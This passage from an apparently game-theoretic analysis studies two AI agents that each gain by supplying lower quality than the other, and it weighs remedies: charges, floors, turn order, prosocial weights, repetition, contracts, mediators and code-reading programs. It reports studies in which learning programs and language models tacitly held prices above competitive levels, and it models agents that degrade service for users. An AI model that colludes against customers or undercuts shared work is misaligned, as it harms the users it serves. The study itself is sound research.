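For the published table over 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.29 points per round.

A guarantee about regret says less about behavior than one might expect. Suppose the agents spend equal numbers of rounds at (4,4), (5,5), (6,6) and (7,7). Each averages (6 + 7 + 8 + 9)/4 = 7.5. An agent that had always chosen the same level against this partner would have averaged:

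| Fixed level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 6.75 | 6 |

No fixed level would have earned either agent more than 7.5, so neither has any regret, and service quality averages 5.5. A schedule with two rounds at (7,7) for every round at (5,5) raises both payoffs and service quality. Each agent averages 8.33, exactly what it would have earned by always choosing 5 or always choosing 6. Service quality averages 6.33.

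Two programs could sustain such a schedule and keep the guarantee. Each would follow the schedule until its partner departs from it, then switch permanently to exponential weights. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) similarly proves that two sellers can hold prices arbitrarily high without regret. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) shows that players without regret may even use only strictly dominated choices, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that they may do so in every period while their regret vanishes at the best possible rate.

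These are existence results about algorithms chosen or built for the purpose. Exponential weights on its own behaves as Conitzer and Oesterheld expect. With a constant learning rate, it is what Nisan and Zerah call mean-based, meaning that it learns to avoid any choice that has earned less on average than another. Since the mixture of 6, 4, 2 and 0 always earns more than 7, at least one of those four levels has a higher average than 7. A mean-based agent therefore drops 7, then the lower levels in turn until only 0 is left.

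Nisan and Zerah want a guarantee that covers more kinds of learner, so they require only that an agent avoid choices that some other single choice has beaten in nearly every round. Such agents can't keep prices high in Nisan and Zerah's market, but they can keep quality high in the service game, because single prices dominate one another in that market and single quality levels don't in the service game. On the four-level schedule, for example, 7 does at least as well as any given alternative in at least a quarter of the rounds, so an agent that uses it meets the requirement.

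### Regret about each choice separately

Both schedules fail a stricter condition, which is that agents have no swap regret. An agent has swap regret if it could have earned more by always replacing one particular choice with another, for example by choosing 6 every time it had chosen 7. In every round of both schedules, the agents tie at a level above 0, so an agent would have earned one more point each time by going one level lower.

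Hartline explains that when all players' swap regret vanishes, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, and that a standard conversion turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The only correlated equilibrium of the service game is (0,0), so agents without swap regret spend almost all their rounds there in the long run.

A small swap regret is not always so informative. In *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, Wu, Xu and Yao (2021) give a game with ten choices per player in which a leading algorithm needs 10¹³ rounds to guarantee a swap regret of one billionth. Even play that meets this standard may never include the game's only equilibrium. Swap regret is more informative in the service game if the agents always tie. Each agent's swap regret then equals the share of rounds they spend above 0, so a swap regret of 0.01 allows good quality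 in at most 1% of rounds. The calculation is less simple when their levels differ.

### How long the slide takes

Wu and colleagues also prove that a family of standard methods, including exponential weights and a form of gradient ascent, can take exponentially long to remove dominated choices. In their "diamond in the rough" games, players must give up low choices one at a time to reach the best outcome, and a player who moves up too early incurs a heavy penalty. With K choices and a large enough penalty, one of the players has at least a one-in-four chance of giving the equilibrium choice no probability during the first 3^(K−2) rounds. In a version with 20 choices, the standard methods completed only five or six of the 38 rounds of deletion in a hundred million rounds of play.

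The theorem doesn't apply to the service game, which has no such penalty, but the delay has the same cause. A choice that did well for a long time has built up a high total, and its successor needs a similar amount of time to overtake it.

Fictitious play, another member of the family, shows this. Each agent chooses the best reply to all of its partner's past levels, and takes the lower level in a tie. Suppose both start at 7. After one round, 6 has the best record, so both move there. Level 5 is one point behind 6 after the round at 7, and gains a point on it in each round at 6. One round at 6 therefore ties the two levels, and both agents move to 5. Level 4 is by then two points behind 5 and needs two rounds to catch up.

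| Level | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent there | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | all the rest |

The agents reach 0 in round 65. Each further level doubles the time, because the next level down has lost a point in every earlier round and recovers only one point per round. In general, every step multiplies the length of the history by

ε/(ε − 2δ).

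With levels up to 400 and the same bonus of 4, the agents are still at 380 after a million rounds, and they need 2³⁹⁹ rounds to reach 0. In the version on Conitzer's slides, the factor is 11 and the descent takes more than two billion rounds. Finer steps don't remove the delay, because as δ shrinks, the total time approaches a value on the order of e^(2Q/ε), or e²⁰⁰ when the bonus is one percent of the range.

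Near alignment therefore protects users from learners of this kind, even though it doesn't change the equilibrium. Good quality lasts longer when the bonus is smaller relative to the range. The example starts at the top, but this matters little, because against a partner that tries every level equally often, the best levels with a bonus of 4 are three and four below the maximum. On a long scale, agents that begin by sampling every level therefore soon move toward the top. Quality falls faster when one agent lowers its level before the other, because the undercut agent gains more by following, though its past record still slows it.

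A short memory removes the protection. If each agent looks only at the last 100 rounds, a new level takes about 50 rounds to overtake the old one, however long the agents have been playing. They then fall from 400 to 0 in about 20,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues build forgetting into their algorithm by giving old payoffs less and less weight, and prove that it removes all dominated choices in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially. This is an improvement in their diamond games, where the last surviving choices are the best for everyone. They also test the algorithm on a used-car market in which deleting dominated choices leaves no cars for sale, and the market collapses much sooner than it does under standard methods. The algorithm would also do more harm than standard methods in the service game.

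Noise may stop the slide before it gets far. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2023) starts from the noisy best replies of quantal response equilibrium, but lets players become more precise only while play is steady. In a traveller's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200 and a reward of 10, more precise players eventually overreact to each other's changes. Precision then stops rising, and the most common claim is 160. How far claims fall below the maximum doesn't depend on the length of the range unless the reward is large. When the reward exceeds 40, the best claim is the lowest one, and a little extra noise in carrying out choices is enough for play to unravel completely. Compte notes that players who adjust more gradually would be more stable and end closer to equilibrium, so cautious learning might produce worse results here.

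### Q-learning, memory and foresight

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of the value of each choice. It usually takes the choice with the highest estimate and sometimes experiments at random. In the simplest version, it then moves the estimate for that choice part of the way towards the payoff it just received. Unlike an agent using exponential weights, it doesn't observe the payoffs that the other choices would have given.

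The argument for mean-based agents compares the levels over the same rounds, but a Q-learning agent's estimate for level 7 may date from when its partner was at 7, and its estimate for level 4 from when its partner was at 3. The argument therefore doesn't apply to Q-learning agents, and the 2023 claim needs a separate proof for them. They probably wouldn't stay at one high tie forever, because if they keep experimenting, they discover that the level below yields one point more.

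More elaborate Q-learning agents also remember the last round and look ahead. They keep a separate estimate for each choice in each situation, which adds the value of the situation the choice leads to to the current payoff. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published the best-known test of such agents in 2020, using two simulated sellers whose programs remembered each other's last prices. A seller that cuts its price slightly below its rival's wins more customers, so it faces the same kind of temptation as an agent in the service game. By Nisan and Zerah's account, the programs usually kept prices well above the competitive level and captured roughly 70% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

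Nisan and Zerah ran two mean-based algorithms, one of them a form of exponential weights, in the same market, and prices fell to the competitive level. They attribute the difference to foresight rather than memory. If an agent runs a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each remembered situation, the combined agent still avoids dominated choices, so memory alone doesn't let it keep prices up. An agent that also values the future can learn that a price cut today leads to a price war tomorrow. In the service game, it could learn that undercutting at (7,7) earns 10 points but is followed by many rounds of low quality. Such an agent is learning to play a repeated game, which has other equilibria, so it falls outside the claim's natural scope.

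### Language models that set prices

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed long and costly training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models, which are already trained, in a similar market. They gave each model past prices and its own sales, and instructed it to maximise long-run profit. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The paper's August 2026 revision reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

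The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-run profit, profits came close to those of a monopoly. When they instead included the point that a lower price might sell more units, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The first wording also led the models to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset some sessions to an earlier point, replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the sessions continue. Prices rose substantially. Passages about undercutting lowered prices.

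This is fairly good evidence that language models can resist undercutting a rival they expect to meet again, but weaker evidence about the service game. In the market, demand shifts gradually with the difference in price, whereas in the service game an agent wins the whole bonus by contributing just one step less than the other. The models were also told to seek long-run profit, and a model rewarded separately for each task may have no reason to look ahead. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) finds that models also divide up markets when firms choose quantities, but that setting lacks the step-by-step undercutting of the service game.

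Hartline discusses no-swap-regret algorithms as a way to think about regulating collusion, because sellers that use them can't keep prices high against each other. Two agents built to that standard would benefit shoppers when setting prices, but would give users of a service they produce together the lowest quality on the scale.

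## Changing payoffs, standards and the order of moves

If learning agents tend to settle on (0,0), a designer can try changing the game. Several changes work in theory, but they differ in what the designer must observe and in whether they make (7,7) the only equilibrium or one of several. The figures below use the published game, with levels from 0 to 7 and a bonus of 4, except where the steps between levels are finer.

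### Cutting the bonus or charging for it

The simplest repair is to shrink the bonus below 2δ, so that every tie holds. Shrinking it below δ is better, because the higher of two neighbouring levels is then also the safer choice. An operator who pays the bonus can do this without observing anything new. But if the bonus is an error in what the agents learned to want, nobody can simply reduce it, and the operator has to offset it with a charge.

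Suppose the agent with the strictly lower level pays a charge t. An agent that undercuts a tie then gains ε/2 − δ − t, so any charge above ε/2 − δ, here 1, makes undercutting unprofitable. With a charge of 1.5, an agent that drops from (7,7) to 6 gets 6 + 4 − 1.5 = 8.5, instead of the 9 it would get by staying at 7.

Every other tie is then an equilibrium too, and the confidence an agent needs in its partner to stay put falls from ε/(2δ) to

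ε / (2(δ + t)).

This is 80% for a charge of 1.5 and 50% for a charge of 3. No charge of this kind removes (0,0), because an agent that moves up alone still loses its half of the bonus.

The operator can remove (0,0) by passing the charge on to the agent with the higher level.

| Rule | Lower agent gets | Each gets in a tie | Higher agent gets | Equilibria in fixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published game | q + 4 | q + 2 | q | only (0,0) |
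| Charge of 1.5, kept by the operator | q + 2.5 | q + 2 | q | every tie |
| Charge of 3, passed to the higher agent | q + 1 | q + 2 | q + 3 | only (7,7) |

Under the last rule, an agent that moves up from a tie gains 1 instead of losing 2. Level 7 does at least as well as any other level whatever the partner chooses, and (7,7) is the only equilibrium even if the agents can choose at random. These results require only a charge above ε/2, which is 2 here, however fine the quality steps are. The agents still compete over a fixed sum, but now the higher contributor wins. The operator doesn't need to put in any money, since the two payoffs still add up to 2q + 4 in every cell.

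The operator only needs to know which agent contributed less, not how much either contributed. *How to share it out* (2017) uses similar information in a more general model of teams, where output depends on the sum of the members' efforts. It derives a rule that divides all the output among the members and still leads them to exert efficient effort, for instance by treating a ranking of their efforts as a contest.

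The ranking can also be somewhat unreliable. If the operator names the wrong agent with probability r, and picks one at random in a tie, the charge has to exceed

ε / (2(1 − 2r)).

The charge is 4 points if the ranking is wrong a quarter of the time and 10 points if it is wrong 40% of the time. Agents that dislike risk might object to losing 10 points for a partner's poor work, so a more accurate ranking is still useful even though a larger charge can make up for its errors.

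### Rewarding the quality of the whole

An operator who can see only the finished service has fewer options. If a reward for service quality replaces the agents' whole payoff, the bonus disappears and both agents want the same thing. If the operator can only add a reward, say k points for each point of service quality, the bonus is still there. Undercutting a tie gains ε/2 − (1 + k)δ, so the reward works only if

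k > ε/(2δ) − 1.

In the published game, k has to be above 1, which more than doubles what the agents already get from quality. With steps of 0.1, k has to be above 19.

Rewarding agents for reaching a target takes fewer points. Suppose each agent gets an extra B points only if service quality is 7. Any B above 1 makes (7,7) an equilibrium, and a B of 2 is enough for any step size, because an agent that undercuts by any amount loses the whole reward. But (0,0) remains an equilibrium. An agent that moves up from it alone doesn't change service quality, so no incentive that depends only on service quality can persuade it to move.

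The operator also has to enforce the target. If quality comes out at 6, that means withholding the reward from both agents, including the one that did nothing wrong.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, explained why somebody outside a team may have to do this. In his model, members bear the burden of their own effort, which nobody else can observe. Rasmusen (1987) restates the main theorem: no contract that gives all of the team's output to its members can lead them to choose efficient efforts. Holmstrom therefore had the principal, who hires the team, run a scheme in which payments don't always add up to the output. For example, the principal can keep the output whenever it falls short of the efficient level.

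Border uses calculus to sketch the reason in *Moral hazard in teams*. A member chooses the efficient effort only if an extra dollar of output raises that member's pay by a dollar. This has to hold for every member, but if they divide exactly what they produce, an extra dollar of output raises their total pay by only one dollar. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only pay that changes smoothly with output, and then gives a better one.

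A similar argument applies to the service game. Suppose the operator can move points between the agents depending on service quality, but cannot add or withhold any. Each agent gains by undercutting at (7,7) unless its payment falls by at least 1 when quality drops from 7 to 6. But one agent's payment can fall only if the other's rises, so the operator cannot deter both. An operator who knows which agent was lower can deter both with the charge that moves points from the lower agent to the higher one, which also adds and withholds none.

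This problem comes from the bonus rather than from the minimum rule itself. *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, by Legros and Matthews, shows that many partnerships escape Holmstrom's conclusion, including ones with Leontief technologies, in which the scarcest input limits output. Suppose two partners can each take one step up at a cost of 2, and output, which they split equally, rises by 5 only if both do. Each then gets 2.5 at a cost of 2, so they can sustain the effort. If output depended on the sum of their efforts instead, a step that cost one partner 2 and added 3 would be worth taking for the partnership, but would bring that partner only 1.5. The minimum rule helps here because neither partner can rely on the other's work. In the service game, each agent already receives the full value of service quality, but the bonus still makes undercutting profitable.

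### An enforced minimum standard

A designer can forbid low quality instead of changing payoffs. Suppose neither agent may supply less than a floor F. The game is then the same, but with levels only from F to 7. The deletions described earlier start from the top and stop at F, so (F,F) is the only equilibrium. Raising the floor by one level therefore raises service quality by one level. With F = 5, each agent gets 7 points instead of 2.

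Agents never exceed the floor, so the designer has to set it at the quality users need. To enforce it, the designer needs to know whether each agent's contribution passes or fails, but does not need to rank them.

Occasional inspections may be enough. If an inspector checks an agent's part with probability π and fines the agent L when the part falls below F, the expected fine is πL. An agent can gain at most ε − δ, here 3, by choosing a level below F instead of F. It gains that much when its partner is below F and it goes one step lower than its partner. An expected fine above 3 therefore makes F strictly better than any lower level. If the inspector checks one part in ten, the fine has to be more than 30. An expected fine between 1 and 2 would make (F,F) an equilibrium but leave (0,0) as another, because when both agents are at 0, each would rather risk the fine than move up alone.

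A floor also helps if it binds only one agent, which matters to a designer who controls only one of the two. Suppose agent 1 must supply at least 5 and agent 2 is free. In equilibrium, agent 2 chooses 4 and collects the bonus. Agent 1 can't go below 4, so it gets 4 points at any level it is allowed to choose. With a floor of F, service quality is F − 1. A designer who locks one agent at 7 therefore gets a service quality of 6, even if the other agent cares about its bonus as much as before.

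### Choosing in turn

Locking one agent into a level has much the same effect as letting it go first. Suppose agent 1 chooses a level that it can't change afterwards, and agent 2 sees it before choosing. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last move first. Agent 2 will undercut any level above 0 by one step, and agent 1 can foresee this. Agent 1 therefore gets c − 1 if it chooses a level c above 0, and 2 if it chooses 0, so its best choice is 7, which gives it 6.

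Agent 2 then chooses 6 and gets 10. Service quality is 6 instead of 0, and both agents do better than at (0,0). The only condition is that

Q − δ > ε/2,

since otherwise agent 1 prefers half the bonus at the bottom. In the prisoner's dilemma in the corner of the table, which has only levels 0 and 1, the condition fails and going first doesn't help. With a bonus of 4, the range has to extend to at least level 4.

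The result also holds for three agents choosing in sequence, if those at the lowest level share the bonus. The last agent undercuts the lower of the first two levels by one. If the first agent chooses 7, the second can choose 7 and get 6, or choose 0, in which case the last agent also chooses 0 and each gets 2. The second agent therefore chooses 7. The first agent faces a similar choice and also chooses 7, so the levels are 7, 7 and 6. With more agents in the sequence, only the last one undercuts, so service quality is still 6, whereas larger groups make undercutting more tempting when everyone chooses at once.

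In the medical example, the work has a natural order because the transcript must exist before anyone can translate it. But the translating agent must be able to judge the transcript's quality, and the transcribing agent must not be able to swap in a worse version later. Where the work has no natural order, the designer has to impose one, because the agent that goes last gets 10 and the other gets 6, so both would rather wait.

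Revisions do no harm if the agents know who moves last. If agent 1 may revise its level once after agent 2 has chosen, agent 2 is effectively the first mover. It chooses 7, and agent 1 ends at 6. The arrangement fails if each agent can make a final change that the other doesn't see, because they are then effectively choosing at the same time. It also fails if the agents consider only their next payoff, because they then undercut each other down the scale.

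Suppose agent 1's work is hidden, and agent 2 gets a reading of its level that is nearly always right but could show any level by mistake. The pair (7,6) is then no longer an equilibrium in fixed levels, however rare the errors are. If agent 2 is certain that agent 1 will choose 7, it treats any other reading as an error and chooses 6 regardless, so agent 1 can drop to 5 and take the bonus. To prevent this, agent 2 has to respond to the reading, which it will do only if it thinks agent 1 might really have chosen another level.

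Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a related idea called disarmament, in which players take turns giving up some of their options. An agent that verifiably gives up levels 0 to 6 here raises its own payoff from 2 to 6, even though having more options usually doesn't hurt a player. They stress that the other player must be able to verify each step before proceeding, and that the schedule must never give either player a reason to stop. They suggest that AI agents might do this by committing lines of code in turn.

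### Caring about the other agent's payoff

A designer may instead be able to change what the agents want. Suppose each agent adds α times its partner's payoff to its own. Undercutting a tie gains the agent ε/2 − δ and costs its partner ε/2 + δ, so it stops being worthwhile when

α ≥ (ε − 2δ)/(ε + 2δ).

In the published game, this weight is one third. At that weight every tie is an equilibrium, but staying at the higher of two neighbouring levels is the safer choice only if α is above (ε − δ)/(ε + δ), which is 60% here.

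*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures the same thing differently. It gives each player an extra payment of λ times the total payoff of all players, and finds the smallest λ that makes a best outcome an equilibrium. For the traveller's dilemma, this is (R − 1)/2, where R is the reward. Basu's reward of 2 gives λ = 1/2, which is equivalent to α = 1/3. This λ is a player's one-dollar gain from undercutting divided by the two players' combined loss of two dollars.

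If quality is continuous, an undercut can be so small that the total loss is close to 0 while the agent's gain stays near ε/2. The ratio of gain to loss then has no upper limit, so no finite λ is enough. Apt and Schäfer find the same for Bertrand competition, in which sellers undercut each other's prices.

The next table shows how the remedies change as the steps get finer, with the range held at 7 and the bonus at 4. The middle three columns give the values needed to stop undercutting.

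| Quality step | Charge on the lower agent | Added reward per point of service quality | Weight on the partner's payoff | Service quality if agents choose in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.60 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.90 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 199 | 0.99 | 6.99 |

The effect of an added reward depends only on the quality lost in one step, so the reward has to become very large as steps shrink. Concern for the partner also has to offset the bonus, and with fine steps an agent has to care about its partner almost as much as about itself. A charge never needs to exceed half the bonus. Having the agents choose in turn works better the finer the steps are.

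Both agents also have to care about each other's payoff. Suppose agent 1 has α = 0.9 and agent 2 has α = 0. Agent 1 no longer wants to undercut, but it still slightly prefers matching agent 2 to choosing a higher level, because with a higher level it would lose 2 points of bonus and agent 2 would gain 2 points, which agent 1 values at 1.8. So agent 2 undercuts, agent 1 matches, and the only equilibrium is (0,0). A designer who controls one agent would do far better to fix its level at 7 than to make it almost perfectly considerate.

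### Evidence on prosocial language models

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* for building such concern into AI agents. They use Apt and Schäfer's λ and call agents with a positive λ prosocial. Their main theorem is that rules and contracts always lose some welfare if they can't distinguish between situations that call for different actions. The proof assumes that, whatever rule the designer picks, there are some situations where no best outcome is an equilibrium. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion, and Huang and colleagues accept that it fails where a contract can cover everything that matters. In the service game, a designer who can see which agent contributed less can write such a contract.

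Their definition of a social dilemma also excludes the service game. It requires each cooperative act to raise the total payoff whatever the others do, but an agent that moves up while its partner is at 0 changes nothing. Another of their theorems does apply. If the total payoff falls whenever one agent alone departs from the best outcome, a large enough λ makes that outcome an equilibrium. This condition holds at (7,7), but (0,0) remains an equilibrium.

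The experiments are more informative about hidden effort. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which the players could agree on a contract that a program then enforced. Each player also chose a high or low effort, which the contract could not depend on. The models averaged about 39% on a measure of joint welfare when told to maximise their own payoff, and nearly 100% when told to maximise the group's total. In a version without the hidden choice, the gap was only 16 percentage points and not statistically significant.

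The self-interested models mostly kept to the visible part of the contract, cooperating about 82% of the time, but they held back on effort. A quality floor could fail in the same way if agents meet it on everything an inspector measures and undercut each other on the rest.

These results compare two extremes, since the prosocial models and their partners were both told to care only about the total. Huang and colleagues also estimated λ from how the models played without such instructions. It was close to 0 for four of the five models, and the highest of those four was GPT-5.4 at 0.11. The published service game requires 0.5. The estimates come from other games, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of these models would undercut unless told otherwise. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can bring down a prosocial group, and suggest that agents might inspect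 each other's code before cooperating.

### Choosing the size of the team

A designer may also be able to choose how many agents share the work. One agent that supplies both parts has nobody to undercut. An agent gains more by undercutting in a larger team, so the charge on a lone lower contributor has to be higher. But the gain is always less than ε − δ, which is 3 here, so a designer who charges 3 can enlarge the team without changing the charge.

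Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, studies the choice of team size and rewards together. In the basic model, identical agents spend resources on a task, and the designer sees only a noisy measure of their combined effort. Each agent gets a fixed payment plus a share b of that measure. The agents are averse to risk, which Ray interprets as a safety preference or a limited computing budget. The noise has variance G(n)σ², where G grows faster than in proportion to the number of agents. If a unit of output sells for P, an agent's effort costs c/2 times its square, and r is the degree of risk aversion, the best share for a team of given size is

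b = P / (1 + r c G(n) σ²).

If the team's size is fixed, rewards should therefore be weaker when there is more noise. But if the designer also chooses the size, and G(n) is proportional to n^γ with γ above 1, the best share b is P(γ − 1)/γ. This share doesn't depend on noise, risk aversion or the cost of effort, so the designer responds to them only by changing the team's size. With γ = 2, for example, doubling σ² reduces the best team size by about 29% and leaves b at half of P.

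Ray then adds a supervising agent that can spend resources to reduce measurement noise, and that also needs a reward for doing so. A supervisor is most useful when measurement is moderately noisy, because a simple monitor suffices when the noise is low and motivating the supervisor costs too much when it is high. Better supervisors also make larger teams worthwhile.

The agents in this model add to a total, and none of them gains from contributing less than another. Ray states that the results extend to some production in which agents' efforts reinforce each other, but one bad part does much more damage under a minimum rule. Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* comes closer to a minimum rule, with a model in which one worker's neglect can have major consequences for the whole product. If the employer can monitor each worker's output, firms tend to be large, with weak incentives and low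 pay. If the employer can monitor only the team's output, the pattern reverses, and the difficulty of motivating workers can keep firms below their efficient size. Similarly, a designer who can't tell which part of a many-part service is weak has a reason to use fewer agents.

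## Repetition, contracts, mediators and similarity between agents

The repairs so far depend on a designer who can charge the agents, restrict them, or decide who moves first. Two agents can also keep quality at the highest level with the payoffs in the table unchanged if they expect to meet again, can make a binding agreement, or can predict each other well.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that, under several such arrangements, if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, the enlarged game has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. In the service game, (7,7) qualifies because each agent gets 9 there and 2 at (0,0). The theorem doesn't cover how much each arrangement requires of the agents, but that is easy to work out from the table.

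### Repetition

Suppose the agents supply the service in rounds, and after each round another follows with probability p. Both choose 7 until either chooses something else, and then both choose 0 in every later round. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger.

An agent that undercuts gets 10 instead of 9 in that round, and then 2 instead of 9 in every later one. It gains 1 point now and loses 7 points in each of the p/(1 − p) further rounds it can expect. It therefore keeps to the plan if 7p/(1 − p) is at least 1, so if p is at least 1/8. For other games, the gain is ε/2 − δ and the loss per round is Q, which gives

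p ≥ (ε/2 − δ) / (Q − δ + ε/2).

The threat is credible, because once both agents are at 0, neither gains by moving up alone.

When agents are nearly aligned, this repair needs only a very small chance that they will meet again. With a bonus of 4 and levels up to 400, a chance of 1 in 401 is enough. In the million-pound game, it is about one in a hundred million. The prisoner's dilemma in the corner of the table, with the same bonus but only levels 0 and 1, requires a chance of one half. The long range of quality does a lot of damage when the agents meet only once, but repetition makes it useful because they have more to lose. The required chance is still small when the steps are finer. If quality is continuous and the bonus is one percent of the range, it is about half of one percent.

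A tie at any level q above 0 can be sustained only if p is at least 1/(q + 1). That minimum is 1/2 for (1,1) and 1/4 for (3,3), so the best service is the easiest to sustain. But the agents need not choose it. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to the folk theorem, a family of results on the vast range of equilibria that repeated games usually have. If another round follows 80% of the time, every tie in the table is an equilibrium, including 0 in every round. The agents could even settle on agent 1 undercutting in every round, since agent 2 would then get 6 each time, more than the 2 it would get after a breakdown.

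The grim trigger also gives the users the lowest quality forever if either agent slips once. A milder plan is for both agents to spend one round at 0 after a slip and then return to 7. An agent that undercuts then loses 7 points in the next round only, so the plan works if p is at least 1/7, barely more than the grim trigger requires. The milder plan seems clearly better for the users.

Repetition fails if the agents know which round is the last. In that round, they have no later cooperation to protect, so they choose 0. Since they expect this, they also choose 0 in the round before, and so on back to the first. A designer who relies on repetition should therefore keep the number of rounds uncertain.

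Agents that change partners every round can use the same threat if each new partner sees their record. The record has to be fairly detailed, because an agent that chose 0 may have been letting down a good partner or punishing a bad one. Under the rule Tewolde and colleagues use in their proof, an agent loses its good standing only if it departs from the plan when its partner is in good standing. To apply the rule, agents also need to know about their partners' earlier partners. With complete records, the calculation is the same as with a fixed partner, and the threshold is again 1/8.

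Partial records are riskier. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a study by Moon and Conitzer (2015) in which news of a defection spread through a social network. As conditions changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly dropped from everyone to no one. A system that works well may therefore be close to collapse without any prior decline.

### Contracts

Agents that meet only once can agree on payments that depend on what each does. Suppose they agree that the lower contributor pays the other agent. As with an imposed charge, a payment of just over 1 is enough to keep both agents at 7, but (0,0) remains an equilibrium. Neither agent pays anything if both keep to the agreement.

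Tewolde and colleagues use a stronger contract in their proof. In the service game, it would let an agent at 7 collect a payment M from a partner at any lower level. If M is just over 3, then 7 is the best choice whatever the partner does, so agents don't need any particular beliefs about each other to choose it. For example, if M is 3.1 and the partner is at 5, an agent gets 8 by choosing 4, but 5 + 3.1 = 8.1 by choosing 7.

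Both agents still have to accept the contract. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to refuse, accepting makes no difference, so both refusing and choosing 0 remains an equilibrium. This equilibrium looks fragile, though, because a contract that needs both signatures can't hurt an agent that signs alone, and if both sign, each gets 9.

Contracts also have practical limits. Someone has to observe what each agent did and enforce the payment, and the agents need a form of payment they both value. Two hospitals can pay each other money, but if the bonus is an error in what an agent learned to want, it is unclear what the agent would accept as payment. Contracts may not be enough if each agent can only commit to payments on its own. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that players of a prisoner's dilemma don't reach cooperation in this case.

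### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. In the service game, the rule could be to choose 7 for both agents if both delegate, and 0 for an agent that delegates alone.

If both agents delegate, each gets 9. If one stays out, the mediator chooses 0 for its partner, and the agent that stayed out gets at most 2. Delegating is therefore an equilibrium for any size of bonus and any size of quality step, and it requires no payments. The trusted adviser could only recommend levels, and if an agent knows its partner will follow advice to choose 7, it prefers to choose 6. A mediator avoids this problem because it makes the choice itself and responds when an agent stays out.

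Both agents staying out and choosing 0 is still an equilibrium. But neither would lose by delegating in that case, because the mediator would choose 0 for it.

Under this rule, users get nothing if even one agent doesn't delegate. A milder mediator could choose 5 for an agent that delegates alone. Its partner's best reply would then be 4, which gives the partner a payoff of 8, still less than the 9 it would get by delegating. Users would get a service quality of 4 instead of 0. But delegating would no longer be safe, because an agent that delegates alone while its partner chooses 0 would get 0 instead of 2.

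All this assumes that the mediator can set the quality of both parts. A company that hosts both programs might be able to, but a third party that sees only their output couldn't.

### Programs that read each other's code

Conitzer and Oesterheld also consider AI agents whose code is open to inspection, perhaps because customers or donors insist on it. Each owner submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program, adapted to the service game, chooses 7 if the other program is identical and 0 otherwise. If both owners submit it, each gets 9. If one owner submits a different program instead, the other's program chooses 0, and the owner who switched gets at most 2.

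This equilibrium is fragile, because an extra comment in one program's code would bring the service down to 0. Programs that do different jobs, such as transcribing and translating, also can't be identical as a whole, though their owners could perhaps agree on a shared module for choosing quality.

In 2019, Oesterheld published a more robust program called εGroundedFairBot, where ε is a small probability rather than the lower-contributor bonus. In a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates outright 1% of the time. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. A version for the service game would choose 7 with probability g, and otherwise simulate the partner's program and choose the same level.

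If two of these programs are paired, each simulates the other, which simulates the first in turn. This would go on forever without the random element, but each program in the chain has a probability g of stopping with a 7, which the programs before it then copy one after another. When g is 1%, the chain averages about a hundred runs.

Suppose an owner submits a program that always chooses 6 instead. It meets a partner at 6 with probability 99% and a partner at 7 with probability 1%, so it gets 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 10 = 8.02 on average, less than the 9 from cooperating. In general, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

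g < 2δ/ε,

which is one half in the published game. Finer steps make the program slower. With steps of 0.01 and the same bonus, g has to be below half of one percent, so a chain takes more than 200 runs on average.

The two programs no longer have to be identical. A program of this kind also chooses 7 when it meets one that always chooses 7, and it loses little against one that always chooses 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention other programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate too. They also note as a limitation that the whole approach assumes rational owners and doesn't explain how an agent could work out for itself that it should cooperate. It is also an equilibrium for both owners to submit a program that always chooses 0.

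### Partners that decide alike

An agent may be able to predict what its partner will do without reading its partner's code, because they are similar. Many AI agents run on the same language model, and companies can deploy thousands of copies of one program.

Suppose both agents are at 7, and agent 1 considers dropping to 6. It believes that if it comes to this decision, agent 2 will do the same with probability b and stay at 7 otherwise. Agent 1 then expects 8b + 10(1 − b) = 10 − 2b. This is no better than staying at 7 if b is at least 1/2. For other games the condition is

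b ≥ 1 − 2δ/ε.

The same reasoning can move agents away from the bottom of the scale. An agent at (0,0) that considers jumping to 7 expects 9b, since it gets 9 if its partner jumps too and 0 if it doesn't. So (0,0) is stable only if b is at most 2/9.

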